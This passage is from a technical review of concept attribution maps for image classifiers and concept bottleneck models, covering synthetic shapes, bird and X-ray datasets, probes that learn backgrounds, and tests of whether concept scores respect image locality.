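The method's guarantee covers the step from units to class, but not the step from pixels to units, which uses the black baseline. In a picture of a black cat, the blackest parts of the fur receive zero in every unit's map, and so zero in the sum, even if the selected units respond strongly to them. The "minimal" sets of units can also be large. The most compact variant of the search kept an average of 354 of the 512 image features. Hoarau and colleagues measured the size of these sets and the time needed to find them, but did not test whether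 changing the highlighted pixels changes the units. They mention sensitivity to the baseline as a known concern with gradient methods. A simple precaution for dark subjects is to repeat the map with a white or noisy baseline and distrust any region whose importance depends on the baseline.

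## Synthetic shapes: maps checked against known positions

Nobody knows the correct map for an ordinary photograph, but anyone who pastes a blue square into a picture knows where the evidence for "blue square" is. Brocki and Chung used pasted squares to check their maps of faces. Their network compresses each photograph of 128 × 128 pixels into a hidden code h(x) of 400 numbers, and the concept score s is the dot product of that code with the concept vector v. The input gradient is therefore

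∂s/∂xᵢ = Σₖ vₖ × ∂hₖ/∂xᵢ

Each hidden unit's gradient counts in proportion to its weight in the concept vector, with the weight's sign.

Brocki and Chung changed how the gradient travels back through the network to get cleaner heatmaps. Guided backpropagation drops negative signals, and Rectified Gradient drops weak ones as well, so the result is no longer the true gradient of the score. Guided backpropagation also partly reconstructs the input picture, so a crisp outline of a face in its map gives little information about the concept.

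The maps marked eyebrows and hats much as a person would. For "smiling", guided backpropagation highlighted mainly the mouth and chin, while Rectified Gradient highlighted mainly the teeth and cheeks, although the concept score was the same. The maps marked the blue square but missed most of the black one. They also gave too much weight to bright regions. In one picture of a person in a hat, the map also marked the teeth and parts of a racket.

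A second check used a mouse's olfactory bulb, a part of the brain with known layers. Each input was a 32 × 32 grid recording how active one gene is across a slice of tissue. Brocki and Chung built a concept vector for the inner layer from 50 genes that resembled a gene known to be active there. The map for another gene, *Itm2b*, correctly marked the inner layer. This is weaker evidence than the pasted-square test, because *Itm2b* readings are probably highest in that layer too, and the method tends to favour bright regions.

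### Ten small shapes with known positions

*Explaining AI-based Decision Support Systems using Concept Localization Maps* (Lucieri, Bajwa and colleagues, 2020) introduced a harder test called SCDB (Simple Concept DataBase). Each picture shows a large geometric shape on a black background, with smaller shapes inside it and distracting shapes around it. The pictures imitate skin lesions, in which the signs a doctor looks for often overlap, so the small shapes are semi-transparent and can overlap too. *Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022), a review of the field, lists SCDB beside dSprites, which has one shape per picture. A map that marked everything visible would do well on dSprites but not on SCDB, where a map for "star" must mark only the star and not the shapes near it.

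Ten kinds of small shape serve as concepts. Eight of them determine the picture's class through rules such as "hexagon and star" for the first class and "pentagon and tripod" for the second. The other two, a cross and a line, do not affect the class. The dataset includes a mask for every concept in a picture, drawn as the smallest circle that encloses the shape.

Lucieri and colleagues trained three image networks (VGG16, ResNet50 and SE-ResNeXt-50) to predict the class from 4,800 pictures. They then used a separate set of 6,000 pictures to train linear probes for the ten concepts on each network's last pooling layer. They made two kinds of map from the probes:

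- The occlusion version slides a black patch of 30 × 30 pixels across the picture in steps of 10 pixels and records how the probe's score changes.
- The gradient version keeps only the hidden units with the largest weights in the concept vector, about a tenth of them, and computes the gradients of those units on 15 noisy copies of the picture. One variant averages the squared gradients, and the other, VarGrad, takes their variance.

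The comparison between a map and its mask uses only the top 2% of the map's pixels. Recall is the share of the circle that these pixels cover. Overlap, or IoU (intersection over union), is the area common to the circle and these pixels, divided by the area that either covers.

Occlusion reached a mean recall of 68% over the ten concepts, compared with 38% for squared gradients and 36% for VarGrad. Its recall exceeded 80% for most of the shapes that matter to the class. All three means are far better than chance, since 2% of the pixels chosen at random would cover about 2% of the circle. Occlusion also had the best overlap, but it was only 26%.

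The individual maps were consistent with these numbers. Occlusion could separate shapes even where they overlapped. The gradient maps were sparse and often marked other small shapes as well. For some concepts, they failed on almost every picture.

### A weak test of gradients

Occlusion's better result is not clear evidence that it beats gradients, because the two versions explain different quantities. Occlusion measures the probe's score. The gradient version uses the concept vector to choose hidden units and then ignores the weights, including their signs.

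Suppose, for example, that the probe's score is 3h₁ − 3h₂ and the gradient version keeps both units. Brightening region P raises both units by 1, so the score doesn't change. Brightening region Q raises h₁ by 1 and lowers h₂ by 1, so the score rises by 6. The paper's formula doesn't specify how to combine the two units' gradients. Adding them and squaring the total gives 4 for P and 0 for Q, the reverse of the correct order. Squaring each gradient before adding gives 2 for both regions. Brocki and Chung's gradient, which keeps the weights, gives 0 for P and 6 for Q, matching the changes in the score.

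Leaving out the weights could also explain why the gradient maps marked the wrong shapes. A unit with a large negative weight may respond to a hexagon, so its activation is evidence against "star", but the gradient version treats it like any other unit.

VarGrad measures how much the gradient varies between noisy copies of the input, so it assigns zero to a region where the gradient is constant, even if the score depends on that region. With the 20% noise used earlier, its map would be nearly blank for both yellow-square detectors, including the one whose gradient was (1, 1).

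The scoring also favours occlusion. In a picture of 224 × 224 pixels, the usual size for these networks, the top 2% is about 1,000 pixels, and one patch covers 900. If the recall of 68% and the overlap of 26% came from one typical picture, its circle would be about 24 pixels across, so a patch would just cover it. The highest values in an occlusion map naturally form a compact blob of roughly the right size, while those in a gradient map are scattered along edges.

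The circles also contain a lot of empty space. An equilateral triangle fills only 41% of the smallest circle around it, so a map that marked every pixel of the triangle and nothing else in the circle would have a recall of 41%, close to what the gradient versions achieved. Overlap is limited by the cut, which always marks 2% of the area, while the circle in the typical picture just described covers a little under 1%. Even a perfect map would therefore score only about 44%. Lucieri and colleagues acknowledge that overlap is an imperfect measure for both kinds of map.

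The black patches also help because the background of every SCDB picture is already black. Covering an empty part of it changes nothing, so the map is exactly zero there. A black patch on a photograph of a lawn would change the picture considerably.

The experiment gives good evidence that the probes' scores depend on the right shapes, since covering those shapes changes the scores most. It gives much weaker evidence about input gradients. A fairer test would differentiate the probe's actual score, add integrated gradients, and replace the circles with the exact outlines of the shapes.

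### Better maps from a less accurate probe

All the methods localised best on SE-ResNeXt-50, the most complex network. Lucieri and colleagues conclude that complex networks represent the concepts more accurately, and they cite the probes' accuracy in support. But the accuracies they report run the other way:

| Network | Accuracy on the class | Mean accuracy of the probes |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 97.5% | 85.7% |
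| ResNet50 | 93.5% | 81.1% |
| SE-ResNeXt-50 | 95.6% | 72.8% |

The network with the best maps had the least accurate probes. The columns may be in the wrong order, in which case the conclusion could stand. If the numbers are right, better localisation came with lower accuracy, which is quite possible. Accuracy depends on whether one threshold separates the scores of pictures that contain a star from those that don't, while localisation depends on whether covering the star with a patch changes the score, which can happen without the score crossing that threshold. In that case, good localisation doesn't prove that the network represents the concept well.

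### Sideburns, hats and bald heads

Lucieri and colleagues also tried their method on photographs of faces, using an SE-ResNeXt-50 trained to classify gender. The photographs come with labels such as "sideburns" and "wearing hat" but no masks, so they could only judge the maps by eye.

The occlusion maps for "lipstick" fell reliably on the lips, while the gradient maps often marked the cheeks too. The maps for "sideburns" marked beards in general and never the sideburns themselves. The maps for "goatee" and "mustache" rarely differed from each other, yet the probes for all the facial-hair concepts were more than 80% accurate. The authors attribute this to the network learning a general representation of facial hair, since telling the styles apart would not help it classify gender. This is plausible, but a patch 30 pixels wide is also coarse for separating a goatee from a moustache.

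Occlusion maps for "bald" fell almost perfectly on the forehead and bald scalp, but the probe often misclassified hats as baldness. The colour of the patch could matter here, because a black patch on a bald head removes bare skin and also adds something that looks a little like dark hair. Either change could lower the score, and the map cannot separate their effects.

### Concepts found by splitting up the activations

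All these concepts had names before anyone looked for them. In *CRAFT* (2022), Fel, Picard and colleagues instead let an algorithm find the concepts, and then map each one. They take the pictures that a network assigns to one class, cut them into crops, and record the hidden activations of each crop as a row of a matrix A. They then approximate A as the product of two smaller matrices with no negative entries:

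A ≈ UWᵀ

Each column of W is a concept vector, and each row of U lists how much of each concept one crop contains. With 25 concepts for a class, the method describes each crop with 25 numbers. For "chain saw", the concepts included the engine, the blade, a human head and tree trunks.

For a new picture with activations a, the method keeps W fixed and finds the non-negative amounts u that bring uWᵀ closest to a. The concept score is one entry of u. Because u is the solution to an optimisation problem, not the output of a simple formula, ordinary software cannot differentiate the score directly. Fel and colleagues use implicit differentiation. The best u must satisfy certain equations, which determine how u changes when a changes slightly. The chain rule then gives the gradient of the score with respect to the pixels.

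A case with two hidden units shows how these scores differ from dot products. Let the concept vectors be (1, 0) and (1, 1), and let the activations be (3, 2). The best amounts are 1 and 2, since 1 × (1, 0) + 2 × (1, 1) = (3, 2). As long as both amounts are positive, they equal

u₁ = a₁ − a₂ and u₂ = a₂

Raising the second hidden unit therefore lowers the first concept's score, even though the first concept vector has a zero for that unit. The second concept accounts for the extra activation, and it then also accounts for more of the first unit. A concept's map therefore depends on which other concepts are in the set. If the activations were (2, 3), the best u₁ would be 0 and small changes wouldn't move it, so the first concept's gradient map would be blank.

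The factorisation isn't unique either, so another run could produce different concepts and maps. In an appendix, *CRAFT* states that consistent results aren't guaranteed but reports low variance between runs.

Fel and colleagues tested whether the maps help people predict a network's answers on new pictures. They scored each group by dividing its accuracy by that of people who had trained without explanations. On a task with huskies and wolves, people who saw the concepts and their maps scored 1.53, against 1.38 for those who saw only the concepts. The gap was small on a task with leaves (1.15 against 1.12) and absent on one with two species of fox (0.87 against 0.88). The groups were small, with 32 and 22 people on the husky task. The study is only indirect evidence about localisation, because it did not compare the maps with known positions, and a map can help someone predict the network's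 answer without being right about every region.

### Concepts with a curved boundary

For concepts that no flat boundary separates, the density of Crabbé and van der Schaar compares an image's hidden representation h with N examples of the concept (h⁺) and N counterexamples (h⁻):

ρ(h) = (1/N) Σ κ(h, h⁺) − (1/N) Σ κ(h, h⁻)

The function κ is large when two representations are close. For "striped", a zebra scores highly because it lies near other zebras, and a tiger because it lies near other tigers. Crabbé and van der Schaar map the density with integrated gradients. Plain gradients would work poorly for the clearest examples, because the gradient is zero at the density's peak.

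They also don't test their maps against known positions, and rely on correlations between maps instead. In bird photographs, the maps for "striped back" and "solid back" had a correlation of about −0.86. They take this as a sign that both maps come from the bird's back. But a bird with a striped back is a counterexample for "solid back", and vice versa. If the two concepts used the same photographs with the roles swapped, one density would be the negative of the other. The maps would then be perfect opposites even if they highlighted the branch under the bird.

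### Probes that learn the surroundings

The sideburns probes classified well, but their maps marked something other than sideburns. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) investigated how common this is. They trained probes for 148 kinds of object, such as cars, dogs and buildings, on a late layer of a standard ResNet50. Each probe's training set had 50 pictures with the object and 50 without. The layer has so many hidden values that every probe separated its 100 training pictures perfectly, and a great many other concept vectors could have done the same.

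They then trained a second probe for each object using only pictures that didn't contain the object. For "horse", the positive examples were 50 pictures with no horse in them that the first probe had wrongly classified as containing one. On new pictures, the second probes correctly judged whether the object was present 74% of the time on average, compared with 81% for ordinary probes and 50% for guessing. The two vectors for the same object were also similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62 (1 would mean the same direction). For comparison, the vectors for "sink" and "toilet" had a similarity of 0.44.

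So an ordinary probe can get most of its accuracy from cues that merely accompany the object. Some of these cues may not come from the surroundings. For example, a cow that the probe mistakes for a horse has legs and fur, as horses do, and those are reasonable evidence.

The maps help to show what the cues are. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues use a simple map that splits the probe's score over the cells of the hidden layer:

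map(i, j) = b/(number of cells) + Σₖ vₖ(i, j) × hₖ(i, j)

The cell values add up exactly to the score, so when this map highlights the wrong place, the attribution method is less likely to be at fault than a noisy gradient would be, though information can still move between cells in earlier layers. The maps often marked wheels and the road below for "car", and an upper corner of the picture for "building", which accuracy alone would not have revealed. The authors suspect that the probe uses the corner to check for sky and so tell whether the picture was taken outdoors. The maps did not highlight the rest of the sky, perhaps because the network handles the edges of a picture differently and so encodes position there.

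One remedy is to train the probe on outlines of the object. In a segmentation probe, each cell's contribution has to predict whether that cell lies on the object. Another is pooling, which uses a single weight for each hidden channel instead of a separate weight at every position, so the probe cannot simply learn to look at a corner. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues compared the probes on ordinary pictures and on pictures in which they had replaced everything behind the object with a random background. They also measured localisation as the share of positive attribution that falls on the object:

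| Probe | Accuracy, ordinary pictures | Accuracy, random backgrounds | Localisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages | 80.4% | 53.5% | 14.3% |
| Ordinary classifier | 82.9% | 55.1% | 16.1% |
| Ordinary classifier, pooled | 84.8% | 57.1% | 18.6% |
| Segmentation | 63.3% | 59.0% | 23.1% |
| Segmentation, pooled | 72.8% | 60.7% | 22.5% |
| Average of classifier and segmentation, pooled | 84.8% | 58.6% | 20.5% |

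The ordinary classifier does barely better than guessing once the background is random. Some of the drop may occur because an object pasted onto an unrelated scene looks odd. But the segmentation probe loses only about 4 points under the same change, so the classifier does depend on the background. The segmentation probe's better localisation is less surprising, because its training rewards localisation. Even so, more than three quarters of its positive attribution falls outside the object.

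Brocki and Chung build their concept vectors from the difference of averages, the method that does worst on random backgrounds and on localisation. If 99 of 100 horse pictures contain grass, the one without grass hardly changes the average. A classifier can adjust its boundary to fit that picture, and it improved with more training pictures, while the difference of averages did not.

*ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) keeps the difference of averages but removes the background first. A segmentation model cuts out regions such as "yellow beak", and only these regions contribute to the averages. On held-out regions, the cosine similarity between the concept vector and the region's activations was 0.68, compared with 0.59 for vectors built from whole pictures. This comparison gives *ConEx* an advantage, because the test regions were cut out the same way as its training regions.

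They tested position on whole objects. On ResNet50, the combined map for all of a class's concepts had a mean overlap of 0.76 with the object's outline, against 0.75 for the best competing method. This doesn't show whether the map for "yellow beak" falls on the beak, because a map that marked the wing instead could still contribute to a good outline of the bird.

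## Birds and knee X-rays: maps that miss the named part

Most research on concept bottleneck models uses the Caltech-UCSD Birds dataset (CUB), which has 11,788 photographs of 200 species. Annotators labelled the photographs with attributes such as "grey leg" and marked the positions of 15 body parts, so researchers can check whether a map for "yellow beak" falls on the beak. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues trained bottleneck models on these photographs and on 36,369 knee X-rays. The bird models predict 112 concepts and then the species, while the knee models predict ten clinical signs and then a standard grade of osteoarthritis severity.

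They compared three ways of training the two halves of such a model, g (from image to concepts) and f (from concepts to the final answer):

- Independent training fits g to the concept labels and, separately, fits f to the true concept labels.
- Sequential training fits g in the same way, then fits f to the concepts that g predicts.
- Joint training fits both halves at once, minimising (error on the final answer) + λ × (error on the concepts), with λ = 0.01 for the birds and 1 for the knees.

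The first two produce the same g, and so the same concept maps. In joint training, errors on the final answer also change g, so a concept score can pick up information about the answer that is unrelated to the concept's name.

Margeloiu and colleagues trained models on knee X-rays with a single concept in the bottleneck and measured the typical error in the predicted grade. A predictor given the true value of one concept had an error of 0.59 to 0.80, depending on the concept. The jointly trained models had an error of 0.44 to 0.50, close to the 0.42 they reached with all ten concepts. Their concept score must therefore have carried information about the grade that the true concept does not contain. Even a perfect map of such a score would mark evidence for the grade in general. The independent and sequential models did about as well as the predictor given the true value, so they showed no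 comparable leakage.

### Maps for "wing pattern" and "leg color"

Every map in the paper shows a bird, so this section does not discuss the knee X-rays further. Margeloiu and colleagues traced each concept back to the photograph with input gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, using random noise as the baseline for integrated gradients. A concept such as "wing pattern" consists of several yes-or-no outputs ("solid", "spotted", "striped"), so they mapped each output and averaged the maps.

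The integrated-gradients maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird. For "leg color", none of the three methods highlighted the leg. Both results held for the joint and independent models, so leakage from joint training cannot be the only cause. The photographs came from the training set, and both models had predicted the concepts correctly in all of them.

A few example pictures are thin evidence for a broad claim about bottleneck models. There is no localisation score like the one *CBM-Bench* uses, so a reader cannot tell how typical the pictures are. The averaging could also hide a part that matters. If the maps keep their signs, a striped wing might add 6 to "striped" and take 3 from each of "solid" and "spotted", giving an average of zero even though the wing affects all three scores. The noise baseline also adds speckle, because the difference between the image and the baseline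 varies randomly between neighbouring pixels.

Margeloiu and colleagues blame the models in their paper's abstract, but they are more cautious when they discuss the maps. There, they suspect that existing methods are "ill-equipped to study attribution for concept bottlenecks".

### The same map for different concepts

Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2023) repeated the exercise in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* with a different network, VGG-16, and a different main method, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). They used LRP rules that tend to group relevance into regions instead of scattering it over single pixels.

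The models' maps also spread over the whole bird and most often highlighted the eye. The maps for different concepts often looked alike. In a photograph of a Bewick's wren, "brown crown" and "pointed wings" had almost equal scores (0.9973 and 0.9980) and similar maps. In some photographs, the map for an absent concept looked like the map for a present one with the signs reversed. One map for "dagger-shaped bill" seemed to highlight the right place, but the maps for other concepts in the same photograph highlighted it too. Anyone who saw only the bill map would have thought the model was working as intended. The models could also correctly predict "bill shorter than head" in a photograph where the bill was not visible.

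Furby and colleagues then measured the distance from each map's highest point to the marked body part. With LRP, the distance averaged about 100 pixels in pictures 299 pixels wide. A point chosen at random would average about 114 pixels from a part in the centre of the picture, and more from a part near the edge. Plain gradients did about as well as LRP, and integrated gradients were about a third further off. All three methods explained the same model, so some of the error with integrated gradients comes from the method, but none of the three methods brought the peaks close to the right part.

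### One set of labels for each species

The labels may explain both the misplaced maps and their similarity. CUB's original labels describe individual photographs, but Koh and colleagues converted them into labels for whole species by majority vote. If annotators saw a concept in most photographs of a species, every photograph of that species is labelled as showing it. Male and female mallards therefore have identical labels despite looking very different, and a photograph in which the legs are hidden still has a label for leg colour.

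In effect, the label for concept k comes from a table V with one row per concept and one column per species:

labelₖ(x) = V[k, species of x]

A network that recognises the species can predict every concept correctly without using the part the concept names, so anything that identifies the species also predicts the concept.

A simple case shows what the maps of such a network would look like. Suppose it computes each concept score by adding up the probabilities of the species that have the concept:

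cₖ(x) = Σₛ Vₖₛ pₛ(x)

If the network is hesitating between only two species, then p₁ + p₂ = 1, and any change that raises p₁ lowers p₂ by the same amount. The input gradient is therefore

∇cₖ = (Vₖ₁ − Vₖ₂) ∇p₁

The bracket is 1 for a concept that only the first species has, −1 for one that only the second has, and 0 for one that both or neither have. So every concept gets either one shared map, that map with its signs reversed, or a blank map. Furby and colleagues saw the first two patterns. Such maps would miss the named part but still be faithful, because the score does depend on whatever distinguishes the two species.

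Real bottleneck models are more complicated, but evidence suggests that they tend to behave the same way. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, published in October 2026, compared the species labels with the original labels for each photograph and found that the two sets agree only about 82% of the time. A model whose outputs matched what is visible in each photograph should therefore score about 82% against the species labels, yet the models of Furby and colleagues scored 95 to 97%. The expected score for such a model is probably somewhat above 82%, since only one person labelled each photograph and some of the disagreements are that person's mistakes.

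The audit also trained classifiers to name the species from the original concept labels alone, and the best was right 37.5% of the time. A similar classifier that used the concept scores of a jointly trained bottleneck model was right 69% of the time. Some of the difference may be legitimate, because a score can record how yellow a wing is while a label only records yes or no. But the difference is large enough that the scores may also carry information about the species that the concepts don't express.

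### Playing cards and chest X-rays

If the labels are the problem, better labels should produce better maps. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?*, tested this with artificial pictures of three playing cards on a random background. The concepts are the cards, and the final answer is the poker hand. They made three versions of the dataset, with 10,000 pictures each:

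- In "random cards", any three of the 52 cards can appear together.
- In "poker cards", each type of hand is equally common, so some cards appear together more often than others.
- In "class-level poker cards", each type of hand always consists of the same three cards, just as each bird species always has the same concepts. This version uses only 11 cards.

The networks recognised the cards more than 99.9% of the time in all three versions. Furby and colleagues made maps with LRP and calculated what share of the positive relevance on the three cards fell on the correct one. An even spread would give 33%. For random cards and poker cards, most concepts scored between 70% and 80%. A network trained only to name the hand, with no concept labels, scored about 30% to 40%.

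In the class-level version, most maps missed the right card. The two of hearts, for example, appears only in the straight flush, always next to the four of hearts, so a network can infer either card from the other. The maps for the four of clubs and the four of spades fell on the right card. Each appears in two different hands, which makes it harder to infer from another card.

This comparison is the best evidence so far that the labels matter, because the kind of picture, the type of network and the attribution method all stayed the same. It also separates two possible causes of the poor maps on CUB, where a label can name a part that isn't visible and concepts always appear in the same combinations. In the class-level cards every labelled card is visible, so the fixed combinations were enough to spoil the maps. The comparison isn't perfect, since the class-level version also has fewer concepts.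 The good maps are also some support for LRP, although three separate cards are much easier to tell apart than the overlapping parts of a bird.

The five of clubs shows how a localisation score can make a model look better than it is. The card scored well in the class-level version, but the maps for the five of diamonds and the ten of hearts also fell on it. Those three cards make up the "pair", and the five of clubs is the only one that appears in no other hand, so the network may have used it to recognise the pair. A good score for one concept is therefore more convincing if the maps for other concepts fall elsewhere.

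The results on real images were weaker. CheXpert is a collection of 224,316 chest X-rays with image-level labels that a program extracted from radiologists' reports. Furby and colleagues used 13 findings as concepts, counted uncertain ones as present, and compared the maps with outlines drawn by two radiologists. The average share of positive relevance inside the outline was below 40% for every finding, which is hard to judge without knowing the size of the outlines. The share of negative relevance inside the outlines was almost the same, which suggests the maps did not separate evidence for a finding from evidence against it very well.

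Furby and colleagues also trained models on X-rays that shared a single combination of three, four or five findings. These models produced nearly the same map for every finding in an image. Models trained with labels for individual images localised some findings better, such as consolidation and atelectasis, but those trained on the fixed combinations localised lung opacity better. They suggest that the fixed-combination models used the area of the lung opacity to predict every finding, which would raise the score for lung opacity and lower it for others.

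### Locating the evidence without an attribution method

All these maps depend on an attribution method that may itself be wrong. The October 2026 audit avoids the problem with a network that examines the photograph in patches of 33 × 33 pixels. The score for a concept is that of the best-matching patch, so the position of the evidence is known exactly and no attribution method is needed. The audit trained this network once with species labels and once with labels for each photograph, then measured how often the best patch was close to the correct body part. "Close" meant within about 34 pixels, in pictures 224 pixels wide:

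| Part named by the concept | Species labels | Labels for each photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Head or bill | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| Body | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Wing | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| Tail | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Leg | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| All parts | 0.42 | 0.48 |

A random point would fall within this distance at most 7% of the time. The overall results are far better than chance, but the results for tails and legs are not. At a looser limit of 112 pixels, both versions scored about 0.95, but this means little because a circle of that radius covers up to 79% of the picture.

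The small overall improvement is the net result of two larger changes in opposite directions. With species labels, the network often used the head to predict concepts about the body, wings and tail, presumably because the head is a good guide to the species. This made the head concepts look well grounded, since a network that always uses the head will match the named part whenever the concept is about the head. With labels for each photograph, the maps for body and wing concepts moved towards the right parts, and the head concepts lost some of their advantage. The LRP maps of 2023, which highlighted the eye most often, also fit this use of the head.

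Even with labels for each photograph, more than half of the peaks were too far from the named part, and in this network an attribution method cannot be the cause. In a stricter test, the peak had to be closer to the named part than to another part with the same description, such as the same colour. It was closer 52% of the time with species labels and 57% with labels for each photograph, where guessing would give 50%.

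An ordinary bottleneck model uses the whole photograph, so it may behave differently, but it probably has more opportunity to rely on the species. With species labels, a simple classifier could name the species 43% of the time from the patch network's concept scores, and 72% of the time from those of an ordinary ResNet50 used in its place.

### Important concepts that are absent from the picture

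A post-hoc bottleneck model starts with a network already trained to name species, finds a vector for each concept, and fits a weighted sum of the concept scores to predict the species. *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett, 2025) tested such a model on CUB. It defined a concept's importance in a photograph as the concept's score multiplied by its weight for the predicted species.

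The most important concept was present in only 49.3% of photographs, and in 55.4% of those the model classified correctly. For an American redstart, the top concept was "white throat", although the bird in the photograph has a black one. Some of these mismatches may be less serious than they look, because a concept score can be negative, and a negative score multiplied by a negative weight is positive. The lack of a white throat can therefore properly count as evidence for a redstart, but an explanation that just lists "white throat" would still mislead its reader. When Aysel and colleagues ranked the concepts by score alone, the top one was present in 85.4% of correctly classified photographs. Much of the problem therefore arises when the model weighs the concepts.

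Their maps split each concept score over the cells of the last hidden grid, using the concept vector as the weights. In one photograph of a nuthatch, the map for "grey leg" covered the whole body, and in another photograph the map for "blue crown" highlighted the area around the leg. To measure this, they checked whether the centre of the named part fell inside the map's highest-scoring region:

| Region of the map | Expected by chance | Most important concept | Highest-scoring concept |
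|---|---|---|---|
| Hottest twelfth | 8.3% | 13.3% | 14.9% |
| Hottest quarter | 25% | 33.4% | 39.2% |
| Hottest half | 50% | 59.0% | 54.5% |

These results would be poor even if the maps were only meant to find the whole bird. If the bird fills less than half the picture, a map that marked all of it would include every part in the hottest half. Some of the misses could come from concepts with negative scores, whose parts might have the lowest values in the map. But maps for the highest-scoring concepts, which were usually present, did little better.

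These maps, like those of Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, split up the score itself, so noisy gradients don't explain why they miss the named part. But the network may still have used the leg and stored the result in cells over the body.

### The maps or the models

Huang, Song and colleagues (2024) made a larger comparison with the same difficulty in *On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models*. They drew a box of 90 × 90 pixels around each map's highest point and checked whether it contained the named part. Across eight networks, standard bottleneck models succeeded 11.7 to 26.2% of the time. The box covers 16% of a picture 224 pixels wide, so some of these models did no better than chance. Huang and colleagues' own model, which compares patches with learned prototypes, scored 42.4 to 70.5%.

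The better score could come from a better model or from better maps, because Huang and colleagues mapped the standard models with Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, and their own model with its prototype similarities. *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) also reports misplaced Grad-CAM maps for models trained without human concept labels.

In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, the map for "grey forehead" fell on the underside of the bird. An independent test supports the map, since removing the bird's head lowered the predicted probability only from 86.4% to 82.7%. One photograph proves little about other concepts, but perturbation tests like this one can check a map that looks wrong.

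Tests without maps also provide evidence against the models. For *SUB*, Bader, Girrbach and colleagues (2025) generated 38,400 pictures of birds with one attribute changed, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown. People identified the new attribute 94% of the time. An independently trained bottleneck model did so only 40.8% of the time, although it scored about 96% on ordinary CUB photographs. It still predicted the old attribute in about 48% of the pictures. One would expect these results from a model that recognises the species and fills in its usual concepts.

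Training with labels for each photograph did not clearly solve the problem. The resulting model predicted the old attribute less often, in about 26% of pictures, but it also detected the new one less often (32.8%). It may have become less likely to predict that any concept is present. This tendency was extreme in some of the other models, one of which detected the new attribute less than 1% of the time.

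The evidence that the models are at fault is therefore fairly strong, at least when they learn from species labels. But the attribution methods that Margeloiu and colleagues used could also be at fault, because none of these studies tested those methods (gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients) on a bird model already known to judge leg colour from the leg. If the maps missed the leg in that model too, the original "leg color" maps would be weak evidence about what bottleneck models learn.

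## Changing the rest of the image: does the concept score depend on it?

The "leg color" maps from bird models did not show whether the maps or the models were at fault. Researchers can avoid this problem by testing the model without an attribution map. They change the parts of a picture that have nothing to do with a concept and check whether the concept's score changes. Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) built three measures on this idea in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* and applied them to synthetic shapes, birds and everyday scenes.

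They define a concept's local region as a minimal set of input values that is enough to predict the concept fully. For "red fruit", this would be the fruit's pixels. Rⱼ(x) denotes the local region of concept j in image x. A model respects locality if each concept score depends only on that concept's region. Some concepts need the whole image, so nothing lies outside their region and the test doesn't apply to them.

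Taken literally, the definition includes regions that nobody intends. In a dataset with species labels, a bird's head can predict the colour of its tail, so the head would qualify as a local region for "tail colour". In practice, Raman and colleagues use the positions that annotators marked. The definition is also hard to apply to absent objects, because confirming that a scene contains no apple means checking the whole scene.

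### Three ways to change a picture

All three measures use concept scores between 0 and 1 and average over the concepts. The first keeps the concept's region fixed and lets every other pixel take whatever value moves the score most:

worst-case change = average over j of max |cⱼ(x′) − cⱼ(x)|, over all x′ that equal x inside Rⱼ(x)

Raman and colleagues search for x′ with projected gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the outside pixels in the direction that changes the score fastest. A result of 1 means that changing only the outside pixels can move the score from a certain yes to a certain no.

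The second measure swaps x for another real picture with the same label for concept j:

swap change = average over j of max |cⱼ(x′) − cⱼ(x)|, over real pictures x′ with the same label for j

The third covers regions with a plain colour and compares two results:

own-region change = average over j of |cⱼ(x with Rⱼ masked) − cⱼ(x)|

unrelated-region change = average over j and i of |cⱼ(x with Rᵢ masked) − cⱼ(x)|

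Here i runs over the concepts whose regions do not overlap j's. A model that respects locality should have a large own-region change and an unrelated-region change near zero.

An invented example with two concepts shows how the masking measure works. A photograph shows a bird with a red beak and a white tail, and the model gives these scores:

| Picture | "Red beak" score | "White tail" score |
|---|---|---|
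| Original | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Beak masked | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Tail masked | 0.85 | 0.75 |

Averaged over the two concepts, the own-region change is (0.60 + 0.05)/2 = 0.325, and the unrelated-region change is (0.05 + 0.20)/2 = 0.125. The first is more than twice the second because the "red beak" detector works well. The averages hide the fact that the "white tail" score falls four times as far when the mask hides the beak as when it hides the tail, so the measure is more useful for one concept at a time.

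### Shapes with no shortcut to learn

Each synthetic picture has one, two, four or eight fixed positions, with a triangle or a square at each. Each position has two concepts, "is square" and "is triangle". The shapes are independent, so knowing the shape at one position doesn't help predict the shape at another. The training sets have 256 pictures for one or two positions and 1,024 for four or eight.

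Convolutional networks with three to seven layers all learned the concepts perfectly. Yet the worst-case change in the concept score from altering the rest of the image was at least 0.4 for every combination of network and dataset, and above 0.9 for every seven-layer network. A concept score can therefore depend on pixels outside the concept's region even when those pixels don't help predict the concept.

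Deeper networks usually have more parameters, and each of their units usually takes input from more of the image. Raman and colleagues held each of these constant in turn, and the seven-layer networks still reached 1.0, so they attribute the effect to depth itself. Fully connected networks did not follow this pattern. With 15 units per layer, the worst-case change was 0.97 for one layer, 0.57 for two and 0.74 for three, and some of these averages varied a lot between runs.

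Training the networks differently helped little. Networks trained for 30 epochs or more had perfect accuracy and a worst-case change of at least 0.9. A strong penalty on large weights reduced the worst-case change to 0.5 but also lowered accuracy. Adversarial training, which trains a network on pictures altered to fool it, gave worst-case changes between 0.6 and 0.9.

Comparing only concept scores with labels would not have revealed the problem. Two measures that do this, by testing whether the score for one concept also contains information about others, showed no problem at any depth.

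### What a worst-case change can show

The altered pictures may look unlike anything in the network's training data, and the formula allows impossible pixel values. Raman and colleagues partly answer this objection with a version that penalises distance from the original picture. A heavier penalty lowered the measure, but they still found slightly altered pictures for which the measured change was close to 1.

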